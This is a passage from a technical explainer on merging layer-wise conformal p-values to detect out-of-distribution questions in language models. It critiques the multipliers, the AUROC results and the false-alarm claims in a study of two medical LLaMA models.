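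| 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In these rows, layer 7's p-value u is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. If u is below 0.05, the other two layers give 0.1 − 2u and u + 0.05. Otherwise they give 0.2 − 2u and u − 0.05. Each layer's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so each layer is valid by itself. But the three p-values always average exactly 0.05, so a detector that flags questions with an average of at most 0.05 flags all of these. Its false alarm rate is 10%, twice the intended level.

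Real layers are unlikely to behave like this, but a guarantee that holds under every kind of dependence has to cover such bad patterns too. If the three layers always agreed, the plain average would be valid without correction, and if they were independent, its false alarm rate at ε = 0.05 would be only 0.06%.

### A family of means and their multipliers

Vovk and Wang study a family of means that includes the plain average. For K p-values and any number r other than zero, the mean is

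M_r = ((p₁^r + … + p_K^r) / K)^(1/r).

The mean is arithmetic when r = 1, harmonic when r = −1, and geometric (the K-th root of the product) as r approaches 0. It approaches the smallest p-value as r goes to minus infinity and the largest as r goes to plus infinity. A lower r gives more weight to the small p-values, so the mean needs a larger multiplier to be valid.

The smallest multipliers that work under every dependence are:

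| Mean | 3 layers | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.75 | 4.56 | 7.46 |
| Geometric mean | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest p-value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the geometric mean of the layers' p-values by e (about 2.718) always gives a valid p-value. With five or more layers, using the exact multiplier instead gains almost nothing.

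Vovk and Wang prove that if a multiplier for one of these means works at a single level, it works at every level. A builder who only uses ε = 0.05 therefore can't use a smaller multiplier.

A builder who trusts some layers more than others can also weight them. For a weighted arithmetic mean, the multiplier stays at 2 as long as no layer has more than half the weight. If one layer has a weight w above one half, the multiplier falls to 1/w, but this isn't useful. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, the merged p-value is p₁ + (p₂ + p₃)/3, which is always larger than p₁, so the builder would do better to use the favoured layer alone.

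### Why twice the average is valid

Rüschendorf proved in 1982 that doubling the average is enough. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give a short proof, which works like the proof for the majority vote. Instead of casting a vote, each layer awards the input some points:

points = 2 − 2p/ε, or 0 if that is negative.

A p-value near zero earns almost 2 points, a p-value of ε/2 earns 1, and anything from ε upwards earns none.

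1. For an in-distribution input, a layer awards at most ε points on average. If the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, the average is the area of a triangle with base ε and height 2, which is ε. A valid p-value can only make it smaller.
2. The number of points averaged over the layers therefore also has an expected value of at most ε. As with the vote, this holds however the layers depend on each other.
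3. If twice the average p-value is at most ε, the layers award at least 1 point on average.
4. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most ε.

The example with averages of exactly 0.05 shows that no multiplier below 2 would always work for three layers.

Other ways of awarding points give other merging functions. If each layer awards 1.5 points for p ≤ 2ε/3 and none otherwise, the average across layers reaches 1 when two of three layers award points, which is the corrected majority vote. Awarding ln(ε/p) points for p-values below ε also awards ε points on average, which proves that e times the geometric mean is valid. Vovk and colleagues consider merging functions that scale with their inputs, so that doubling every p-value doubles the merged one. They show that every such function that can't be improved comes from a rule for awarding points.

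The proof also reveals a free improvement. It only needs the average number of points to reach 1, and a layer can't award negative points. A layer with p = 0.9 therefore does no more harm than one with p = ε. For three layers, the improved p-value is the smaller of

- twice the average of all three p-values, and
- twice the sum of the two smallest.

For p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.90, doubling the average gives 0.61, while the improved version gives 0.04. Both versions have the same guarantee, so there is no statistical reason to prefer the doubled average.

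The pseudocode in Gupta and colleagues' paper leaves out the multiplier, although the text includes it. Someone who implements the pseudocode as written gets the plain average, whose false alarm rate can reach 2ε.

### The wrong constant for the harmonic mean

The proof by points doesn't extend directly to the harmonic mean. The points would have to be proportional to 1/p, and for a uniform p-value the expected value of 1/p is infinite. Vovk and Wang instead use results from mathematical finance, where banks need limits on their total losses without knowing how the individual losses depend on each other. For K > 2 they find the multiplier by solving

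y² = K((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y)

for a positive y and computing

a = (y + K)² / ((y + 1)K).

For three layers, y is about 1.817 and a is about 2.746.

Gupta and colleagues instead use ln K, which is 1.10 for three layers. Vovk and Wang state that ln K isn't valid for any finite number of p-values. They give it only as an asymptotic approximation, meaning that the ratio of the correct multiplier to ln K approaches 1 as the number of p-values grows. This ratio converges slowly and is still about 1.5 with 400 p-values.

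A table in their 2018 preprint lists 2.499 as the multiplier for K = 3, but their formula gives 2.746, which is 2.499 × ln 3. The table's entries seem to be coefficients of ln K. This fits the advice next to the table, which includes using 2 ln K for ten or more p-values, since the entry for ten is 1.98. The multiplier e · ln K requires neither the equation nor the table. It is valid for three or more p-values and equals 2.99 for three.

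With ln 3 as the multiplier, the false alarm rate can reach 2.5ε, or 12.5% at ε = 0.05. For a simple example, suppose that 8.1% of legitimate questions get p-values of 0.027, 0.054 and 0.081 from the three layers, in random order, and that all other p-values are 1. Each layer's p-values are valid, because the layer gives each of the three values to 2.7% of questions. The harmonic mean of the three values is 0.044, and multiplying it by 1.10 (ln 3) gives 0.049, so the detector flags all 8.1% of these questions, which is above the guaranteed limit of 5%.

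The error would be hard to notice in more ordinary cases. With ln 3, the false alarm rate at ε = 0.05 would be about 4.6% if the layers always agreed and about 5.2% if they were independent. The error doesn't affect Gupta and colleagues' main results, which use the arithmetic mean. It doesn't change their AUROC for the harmonic mean either, because a fixed multiplier never affects AUROC.

### Three questions, six merged p-values

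The next table merges the p-values of three invented questions. Question A is the one from the previous section that the majority vote did not flag, despite its extreme score at layer 7.

| | 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Question A: 0.0001, 0.06, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × smallest | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.0003 |
| 2.75 × harmonic mean | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.0008 |
| 2.52 × geometric mean | 0.109 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
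| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.167 | 0.040 | 0.173 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean, improved | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| ln 3 × harmonic mean (not valid) | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.0003 |

At ε = 0.05, only the smallest p-value validly flags the first question. Using e instead of 2.52 would raise that question's geometric result to 0.117. Only the arithmetic mean validly flags the second question, because the geometric result is 0.0505 before rounding, just above ε. The arithmetic mean does not flag question A, and neither did the vote, but the other three means do.

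The first column also shows that the constant ln 3 is wrong. Vovk and colleagues prove that no valid merging function that treats all layers alike can give a value below the smallest of 3p₍₁₎, 1.5p₍₂₎ and p₍₃₎, where p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ p₍₃₎ are the sorted p-values. For the first question that limit is 0.03, so such a function cannot give 0.025.

The doubled average of three p-values is at most 0.05 only if they add up to no more than 0.075. A single layer with a p-value of 0.20, which a layer might easily give when it doesn't detect that an input is unusual, therefore prevents a flag whatever the other two p-values are. The improved version no longer lets one layer block a flag, but it still needs two layers whose p-values add up to at most 0.025.

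The builder has to choose the merging function before looking at the p-values. Computing several merged p-values and keeping the smallest has the same flaw as keeping the smallest layer p-value.

### Power when layers agree and when they don't

Vovk and Wang compared the means in simulations where the tests had overlapping or correlated data. The arithmetic and geometric means were more powerful when the tests were very similar. The smallest p-value multiplied by the number of tests was best when the tests were almost independent. The geometric mean did well in most settings, especially with many tests, while the harmonic mean nearly always did poorly.

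The results differ slightly with three layers. The table uses the same invented example as the comparison of voting rules, again at ε = 0.05.

| Rule | False alarm rate, independent layers | False alarm rate, identical layers | Power if all layers react independently | Power if all layers give the same score | Power if only one layer reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × smallest | 4.9% | 1.7% | 83% | 45% | 47% |
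| 2.75 × harmonic mean | 1.9% | 1.8% | 73% | 46% | 32% |
| 2.52 × geometric mean | 0.06% | 2.0% | 54% | 48% | 4% |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.007% | 2.5% | 27% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 2 × arithmetic mean, improved | 0.1% | 2.5% | 49% | 52% | 2% |

The arithmetic mean does best only when the layers give the same score, and in that case the builder gains nothing from reading three layers. Twice the average is then 2p, so the detector flags an input only when p ≤ ε/2 and uses half of the allowed false alarm rate. Reading one layer would give a power of 64% instead of 52%.

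The corrected majority vote has powers of 60%, 57% and 4% in the same three cases, higher than the doubled average in each. This is typical with three layers, because twice the average is below 1.5 times the median only if the smallest and largest p-values add up to less than 1.25 times the median, as they do for 0.001, 0.04 and 0.04. Gupta and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean because it had the highest AUROC of the four they tried, but AUROC doesn't depend on the multiplier.

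Randomisation recovers some of the lost power. Ramdas and Wang show that comparing the plain average with a random threshold whose mean is ε often gives a valid test. For example, if the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2ε, an input with average p-value m is flagged with probability max(0, 1 − m/(2ε)). This probability is at most the average of max(0, 1 − pₖ/(2ε)) over the layers, and each of those terms has an expected value of at most ε.

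With identical layers, the random threshold makes the false alarm rate exactly 5% and raises the power from 52% to about 60%. However, it can miss inputs that the doubled average always flags. At ε = 0.05, it flags the question with three p-values of 0.02 only 80% of the time. It has a 17% chance of flagging the question with p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.20, which the doubled average never flags. As with random tie-breaking, the same input can be flagged on one run and not on the next.

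### Layers without a p-value

A layer has no dropout-tolerance score when switching off 30 neurons never changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues leave such layers out and merge the p-values from the rest. If no layer has a p-value, which happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's queries, they treat the input as in-distribution.

Leaving layers out can break the guarantee, because the set of layers in the merge then depends on the input. Suppose three rare kinds of legitimate question each make up 2.3% of traffic. For each kind, the answer changes at only one layer, which differs between kinds, and these questions get the highest scores at that layer. All other legitimate questions have p-values at all three layers. Each rare question then has a single p-value of at most about 0.024, which doubles to at most 0.048. At ε = 0.05, the detector therefore flags all three kinds, or 6.9% of legitimate traffic.

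The safe choice is to give a missing layer a p-value of 1. The plain doubled average would then be at least 0.67, too high to flag the input at any useful level. This matters for EYE-LLaMA, which often has no score at layer 22. The improved version handles missing layers better because it treats a p-value of 1 like a p-value of ε.

### Combining first and calibrating once

The multipliers keep the merged p-value valid under any dependence between the layers. This is necessary when someone has only the p-values, for example from detectors that different teams calibrated on different data. But the builder of a single detector also has each calibration input's score at every layer, and these scores show how the layers depend on each other for legitimate inputs.

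The builder can therefore combine the layers into one raw score and calibrate it, as with Darrin and colleagues' method. The false alarm rate is then at most ε without any multiplier. The combination can be a sum, a maximum, an average of p-values or a trained model, as long as the builder fixes it before calibration.

Recalibrating the smallest or median p-value, described earlier, works this way but requires splitting the calibration data. A single calibration set is enough if the procedure treats the new input exactly like the calibration inputs:

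1. Score the n calibration inputs and the new input at every layer.
2. At each layer, rank all n + 1 inputs by counting how many of them, including the input itself, score at least as high. The most unusual input gets rank 1.
3. Average each input's ranks over the layers.
4. The p-value is the share of the n + 1 inputs whose average rank is at most the new input's.

Here is an example with only four calibration inputs:

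| Input | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 22 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Calibration 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Calibration 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Calibration 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Calibration 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |

The new input has the lowest average rank, so p = 1/5 = 0.20. Its separate p-values are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, and twice their average is 0.67.

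This p-value is valid because reordering the n + 1 inputs only reorders their average ranks. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, all n + 1 average ranks are therefore exchangeable, and the argument for a single score applies to them. Updating the ranks takes little computation, because the builder stores the calibration inputs' ranks and, at each layer, adds one to the rank of every calibration input that the new input matches or outscores.

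If the layers are identical, averaging leaves the ranks unchanged, and the result is the ordinary p-value of one layer. The detector then uses all of ε instead of half. In the invented example, with plenty of calibration data, the power at a false alarm rate of 5% is:

| Combination, calibrated once | Power if all layers react independently | Power if all layers give the same score | Power if only one layer reacts |
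|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 84% | 64% | 47% |
| Average p-value | 94% | 64% | 18% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 97% | 64% | 31% |

Calibrating once raises the power of the average p-value from 27% to 94% in the first case, although both detectors rank inputs in the same order. The smallest p-value gains little when the layers are independent, because its multiplier of 3 is then close to the right correction.

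Combining first also needs less calibration data. To flag anything at ε = 0.05, the ranking procedure needs at least 19 calibration inputs, twice the arithmetic mean needs at least 39, and three times the smallest p-value needs at least 59.

Merging the layers also helps when scores are coarse. If 30% of legitimate questions have the highest possible dropout score at each layer, no single-layer p-value can go much below 0.30. If the three layers were independent, only 2.7% of legitimate questions would have the highest score at all three, so a combined p-value could be as low as about 0.03. The gain would be smaller if the layers were strongly dependent.

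The ranking procedure's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The bounds for a particular calibration set require a score fixed beforehand, but the average rank changes with the calibration set. A builder who wants such a bound can split the data, or standardise the scores using reference inputs, and then apply the adjustment from Bates and colleagues to the combined score.

Calibrating a combined score doesn't ensure that it detects OOD inputs well. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed scores. If an OOD input raises one score by one standard deviation and lowers the other by the same amount, their sum doesn't change. A detector based on the sum then catches 5% of such inputs at ε = 0.05, no better than flagging at random, while testing the two scores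 separately with a suitable correction catches at least 17%. If the input raises both scores by one standard deviation, the sum catches 41% and the separate tests catch 32%.

### A merged test for the calibration set in hand

Magesh and colleagues conclude from this example that a builder who doesn't know how OOD inputs will behave should merge p-values instead of adding scores. They use Hommel's rule, the one that tries every possible number of votes, and make it stricter by a factor of 1 + η, where η is a margin chosen by the builder. With the p-values in increasing order, the detector flags an input if, for any i from 1 to K,

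p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ εi / (K(1 + η)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor 1 + η allows for an unrepresentative calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate for that particular set is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is stronger than the one Gupta and colleagues rely on, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

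The proof uses the Beta distribution of each score's true false alarm rate. With K scores and K cut-offs, there are K² such rates. Magesh and colleagues require enough calibration inputs that each rate has probability at most δ/K² of exceeding 1 + η times its cut-off. All K² rates then stay within these limits with probability at least 1 − δ, and the usual proof of Hommel's rule applies.

For three layers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this takes about 1,760 calibration inputs with η = 1 and about 19,000 with η = 0.2. However, a large margin reduces power. With η = 1, the three cut-offs are about 0.005, 0.009 and 0.014. If all layers give the same score, the power in the invented example falls from 53% with Hommel's rule to 42%.

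Their experiments used image classifiers. For the network ResNet34, they combined 11 scores: the Mahalanobis distance at five layers, a measure of unusual correlations between activations at the same five layers, and the energy score. The table shows the power at a false alarm rate of 10% when the legitimate images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| OOD images | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, five layers merged | Vote over all 11 scores | All 11 scores merged |
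|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 83% | 88% | 81% | 97% |
| ImageNet | 85% | 97% | 86% | 97% |
| LSUN | 91% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| iSUN | 90% | 97% | 89% | 98% |

Merging five layers of the same score helped on all four sets. The vote, which flagged an image when at least half of the scores passed their thresholds, did worse than the merged test in all 16 comparisons that Magesh and colleagues ran, across two networks and two sources of legitimate images. This is probably because only some of the scores detected a given kind of image. The Mahalanobis distances at layers 2, 3 and 5 often detected ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images but were less useful for house numbers, where layer 4 did better. This is direct evidence, though only for images, that different OOD inputs can be detectable at different depths.

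The table compares detectors at the same false alarm rate, so it doesn't show the drawbacks of the guarantee. With 11 scores, a level of 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee would need about 10,000 calibration images, but the experiments used 5,000. A larger margin would require fewer images but would also reduce power.

### The same test for hallucinations

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, apply this test to a related problem, flagging questions that the model is likely to answer wrongly. They calibrate on questions that the model answers correctly, so a false alarm is a flag on a question that it would have answered correctly.

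The method samples 20 answers to each question from the model and computes four scores from how much the answers disagree. One score, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the groups. Another, lexical similarity, compares the wording of the answers. The calibration set contains 1,000 questions for which at least 18 of the 20 answers were close enough to a reference answer. None of the scores uses the model's internal layers, so the method also works with models that give access only to their outputs.

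They tested four models on two sets of questions, CoQA and TriviaQA, at a false alarm rate of 10%. The merged test caught 57–71% of the questions with unreliable answers on CoQA and 82–91% on TriviaQA. It caught the most in only three of the eight cases, but it never trailed the best single score by more than 4.4 percentage points. Single scores were less dependable. With Llama-2-13B, lexical similarity caught 66% on CoQA, close to the best score, but only 30% on TriviaQA.

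These results show how well the merged ranking works, but they don't test the guarantee. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli set the multiplier empirically to reach a false alarm rate of 10%, and they note that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for the theorem. With η = 1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem would require about 1,670.

With a calibration set of 3,000 questions drawn from CoQA and TriviaQA together, power rose slightly in most cases. That set is large enough, but the guarantee then covers questions from the same mixture, so the false alarm rate on CoQA alone could be above ε if it is below ε on TriviaQA.

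## How the methods compared on two medical language models

Gupta and colleagues tested all four detectors on EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA, using dropout tolerance as the score. The merged p-value had the highest AUROC in every test. However, much of its lead over the raw score can't come from calibration or merging, and AUROC doesn't show how the detectors would perform at a false alarm rate an operator would accept.

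### The experiment and its results

EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA are both versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters. The legitimate questions for EYE-LLaMA came from EyeQA, a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions about the eye. Those for MentaLLaMA came from IMHI, a set of about 105,000 instructions and responses based on Reddit and Twitter posts. The OOD questions came from COVID-QA and from MedMCQA, which has more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Gupta and colleagues removed the eye questions from MedMCQA before testing EYE-LLaMA on it.

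In each run they used a random 20% of the in-distribution data for calibration and the other 80% for testing. These are the AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Raw score, layer 15 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Raw score, layer 22 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
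| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| p-value, layer 15 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| p-value, layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-value (arithmetic mean) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In two further tests, each model received the other's legitimate questions as OOD inputs. The merged p-value reached 0.93 for eye questions sent to MentaLLaMA and 0.82 for mental health questions sent to EYE-LLaMA.

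The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 2 to 37 percentage points of AUROC over the baselines. The 37-point gap is to the layer 7 raw score on MedMCQA, and using the same layer's p-value instead of its raw score already closes most of that gap. Merging p-values across layers adds 6 to 8 points over the layer 7 p-value for EYE-LLaMA and 2 points for MentaLLaMA. Layer 7 was the best of the three single layers, but a builder couldn't have known that in advance. Compared with the p-value of layer 15, in the middle of the model, merging gains 12 to 22 points.

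The majority vote did worse on MentaLLaMA than any of the layers it combined. Missing p-values may be one reason. A layer has no p-value when its answer never changes, so it presumably can't vote, and the majority-vote detector needs two votes to flag an input. The merging detector can flag an input using one layer.

### A p-value keeps the raw score's ranking

At layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA, the AUROC on COVID-19 questions rises from 0.53 with the raw score to 0.77 with the p-value, and calibration can't explain the increase.

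*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that AUROC depends only on how a score orders pairs of inputs, so any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves AUROC unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this and adds that a non-decreasing transformation can change AUROC if it creates ties.

Converting a score into a p-value is a transformation of this kind, with the direction reversed. If input A has a higher raw score than input B, the calibration scores that match or exceed A's score also exceed B's, so A's p-value can't be larger than B's. Each pair either keeps its order or becomes a tie. A new tie appears only if no calibration score equals B's score or lies between the two. Dropout tolerance has six possible values, so if each occurs in the calibration set, there are no new ties and the AUROC stays the same.

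Even if some values were absent, ties could only do so much. In the best case, every wrongly ordered pair becomes a tie and every correctly ordered pair keeps its order. Each wrong pair then counts half instead of zero, so a raw AUROC of A can rise to at most

A + (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2.

For layer 7, this gives the following limits:

| Test | Raw score | Highest AUROC that ties could give | Reported for the p-value |
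|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.53 | 0.765 | 0.77 |
| EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.73 | 0.865 | 0.93 |
| MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Rounding could explain why the first result exceeds its limit, but the other three are well above theirs. The raw-score and p-value rows must therefore differ in something besides calibration, possibly the inputs, the scores, or the way Gupta and colleagues computed AUROC.

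Gupta and colleagues expected a specialised model's answers to survive more dropout inside its own domain. Dropout tolerance separates eye questions from COVID-19 questions fairly well if the p-value rows are right, but barely if the raw-score rows are right, in which case the EYE-LLaMA results give little support to the hypothesis.

### Answers that never changed

One possible explanation is how the methods treat answers that never changed. Gupta and colleagues leave the score undefined for these answers and drop the affected layers from the merge, but they don't say how the raw-score detector handles such answers. Their pseudocode would give them the lowest possible score.

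Suppose the raw-score detector kept these answers at the lowest score, while the single-layer p-value detector left them out of the comparison. At layer 7, 9% of eye answers never changed. Let u be the unknown share of COVID-19 answers that never changed. If the AUROC is 0.77 among the answers that did change, then the AUROC over all answers is

(1 − u)(0.91 × 0.77 + 0.09) + u × 0.09/2.

The first term covers COVID-19 answers that changed, which outrank 77% of the eye answers that changed and all of those that didn't. The second term counts ties between unchanged answers. The total equals the reported 0.53 when u is about 35%. The same calculation gives a u of 40% at layer 15 and 51% at layer 22, where the shares for eye questions were 26% and 44%.

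This explanation fits the numbers, but it requires COVID-19 answers to stay unchanged under dropout more often than eye answers at every layer, which is the opposite of the hypothesis behind the score. It would also mean that the p-value rows leave out many of the OOD questions that are hardest to detect. If the hypothesis is right and at most 9% of COVID-19 answers never changed, then the choice between scoring the unchanged answers lowest, scoring them highest and leaving them out can change the layer 7 AUROC by at most 0.09.

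Rounding is another possible explanation. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the six possible scores run from 0.9927 to 0.9988. Rounding them to two decimals would leave only 0.99 and 1.00, hiding most of the ranking. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations. The share of unchanged answers in each OOD dataset would at least show whether the first explanation is possible.

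The results for different caps on the number of neurons raise a related problem. On a subset of eye questions at layer 15, 59% of answers changed with a cap of 10 neurons, 78% with a cap of 30 and 81% with a cap of 50. Gupta and colleagues count 500 answers that changed under all three caps and 54 that changed only under the cap of 50. If every answer that changed under a lower cap also changed under the higher ones, the 500 would make up 59% of the subset, and about 25 answers, rather than 54, would have changed only under the cap of 50.

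Some answers therefore seem to have changed under a low cap but stayed the same under a higher one. This could happen if the detector switches off the least active neurons on its list first, because a longer list then starts with different neurons. It could also happen if the model's answers are partly random. In the first case, scores computed with different caps aren't comparable, so the builder needs to use the same cap for calibration and live inputs.

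### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC also doesn't reflect the steps that turn a ranking into a guarantee. Li and colleagues varied ε while keeping their scores fixed, which changed the share of OOD inputs caught but not the AUROC. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises the metric for the same reason, because clinical decisions depend on thresholds and AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

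Because a fixed multiplier doesn't affect AUROC, a merging detector with twice the intended false alarm rate can have the same AUROC as a valid one. (The one exception is software that caps p-values at 1, which creates ties among the largest.)

AUROC is a poor guide to power as well. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, compare two artificial scores that both have an AUROC of 0.90. With the first, most OOD inputs look moderately unusual and few look extreme. With the second, many look extreme, but some look entirely ordinary. The p-values of OOD inputs follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution for the first score and a Beta(1/9, 1) distribution for the second, if we ignore errors from a finite calibration set. From these distributions we can calculate the power at a fixed level:

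| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power at ε = 0.05 | 37% | 72% |
| Power at ε = 0.01 | 9% | 60% |

Hennhöfer and Preisach ran a stricter test on batches of 1,000 inputs, 5% of them OOD, with 1,000 calibration inputs. They used a procedure that keeps the expected share of false alarms among all flags below 10%. The first score caught 0.02% of OOD inputs and the second caught 49.5%.

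With dropout tolerance as the score, the single-layer detector at layer 15 probably has no power at ε = 0.05, whatever its AUROC. On the subset of eye questions, 59% of answers changed within 10 neurons and 78% within 30, so roughly three quarters of the questions with a score have one of the two highest values. The detector can flag anything at ε = 0.05 only if at most 5% of them have the highest value. About 70% would then have the second-highest, meaning that almost no answers changed after five neurons and most changed after ten, which seems unlikely.

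The merging detector could have the same problem. At ε = 0.05, it flags a question only if twice the average p-value is 0.05 or less, so at least one layer must give a p-value of 0.025 or less. This requires a layer where at most 2.5% of scored calibration questions have the top score. If no layer meets this condition, the detector never flags anything, and its false alarm rate of zero satisfies the guarantee. Gupta and colleagues show ROC curves but don't report power at any stated ε.

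### Which mean ranked inputs best

Gupta and colleagues also compared four ways of merging the p-values from the three layers. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Smallest p-value (Bonferroni) | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
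| MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

AUROC is a reasonable metric for this comparison because the four functions rank inputs differently. On EYE-LLaMA, the smallest p-value across layers did worse than layer 7 alone. A plausible reason is that when a weak layer gives the smallest p-value, that value alone determines the result, while averaging reduces that layer's influence. On MentaLLaMA, the choice of function made little difference.

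This comparison favours the arithmetic mean because Gupta and colleagues chose it using the same OOD datasets on which they report its performance, and because AUROC leaves out the multipliers that make the merging functions valid. With its multiplier of 2, the arithmetic mean had less power at ε = 0.05 than any other valid merging function in the earlier invented example with three independent layers.

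### Why MentaLLaMA exceeded its false alarm level

Gupta and colleagues plotted the false alarm rate of the merged p-value for values of ε from 0 to 0.5. The rate stayed at or below ε for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it at the higher values of ε for MentaLLaMA. They attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough.

That explanation doesn't fit the experiment's design. The calibration and test inputs came from a random split of the same data, so they are exchangeable whether or not they resemble the training data. Chance could still produce an excess, because the guarantee covers only the average over splits. But the results are averages over five splits, and Gupta and colleagues report low standard deviations, typically around 0.001, so a clear excess would be surprising.

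A more likely explanation is that line 19 of the pseudocode omits the multiplier that would double the average p-value. The table shows the false alarm rates we would expect from three layers with uniformly distributed p-values.

| ε | Doubled average, independent layers | Doubled average, identical layers | Plain average, independent layers | Plain average, identical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
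| 0.1 | 0.06% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 15% | 12% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling keeps the rate at or below half of ε in both cases, so a small fluctuation couldn't push it above ε. Without doubling, the rate approaches ε at the upper end of the range, where MentaLLaMA's rate exceeded ε. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a slight fluctuation or an unfavourable dependence between the layers would be enough to push the rate above ε.

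Dropping layers without a p-value can also break the guarantee, as the previous section showed, but doing so by itself would take an unusual pattern. If only one layer has a p-value, the doubled rule flags the input when that p-value is at most ε/2, which leaves a wide margin, while the plain average flags it at ε or below, which leaves no margin. Dropping layers and using the plain average could therefore produce an excess more easily together than either could alone.

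The missing multiplier seems the most likely cause, but the paper's results aren't enough to confirm it. Rerunning the experiment with the multiplier, and with a p-value of 1 for every missing layer, would show whether the excess disappears.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the Bonferroni method had a higher false alarm rate than the other functions at a given ε. With three independent layers and the correct multipliers, the rate at ε = 0.5 is 42% for the Bonferroni method and 7% for the doubled average. Both are below the 50% that the operator has agreed to accept, so the higher rate needn't be a fault.

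### Format, length and familiarity

Even a correctly computed AUROC may partly reflect the format of the questions, not just their topic. MedMCQA consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, and dropout tends to change the answers to such questions sooner, as seen earlier in the figures for eye questions.

The AUROCs for EYE-LLaMA fit this suspicion, as Gupta and colleagues point out. The merged p-value reached 0.91 on MedMCQA but 0.83 on COVID-QA, which has no multiple-choice questions. For MentaLLaMA, the two AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.95, so format can't be the only explanation.

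Comparing MedMCQA only with multiple-choice eye questions would remove the difference in format. This comparison could have unusually few other confounding differences, because some of the eye questions may come from the same exams as the MedMCQA questions. *Language Enhanced Model for Eye (LEME)*, a paper on a competing eye model, reports that two fine-tuned versions of EYE-LLaMA were trained on part of MedMCQA.

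Prompt length could matter for COVID-QA. Each question comes with a passage that averages about 6,000 tokens, and LLaMA 2 can process only 4,096 at a time. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they included the passages in their prompts. If they did, the COVID-19 prompts would have been far longer than a typical eye question, and many would have exceeded the model's limit.

The developers fine-tuned the two models on EyeQA and IMHI, and Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the training questions from their tests. If they kept those questions, the detector may partly separate questions the model has seen from questions it hasn't, and a new question about the eye could look OOD. The false alarm plots wouldn't show this, because the calibration and test questions would be equally familiar to the model.

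### The judge, the calibration set and the running cost

Gupta and colleagues tried two other judge models for deciding whether an answer had changed. At layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA, LLaMA 3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.79 on COVID-QA, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4o. DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, handled medical terms poorly. The 0.02 difference between LLaMA 3 8B and GPT-4o is as large as the merged p-value's lead over layer 7 on MentaLLaMA, so the choice of judge can matter as much as merging p-values across layers.

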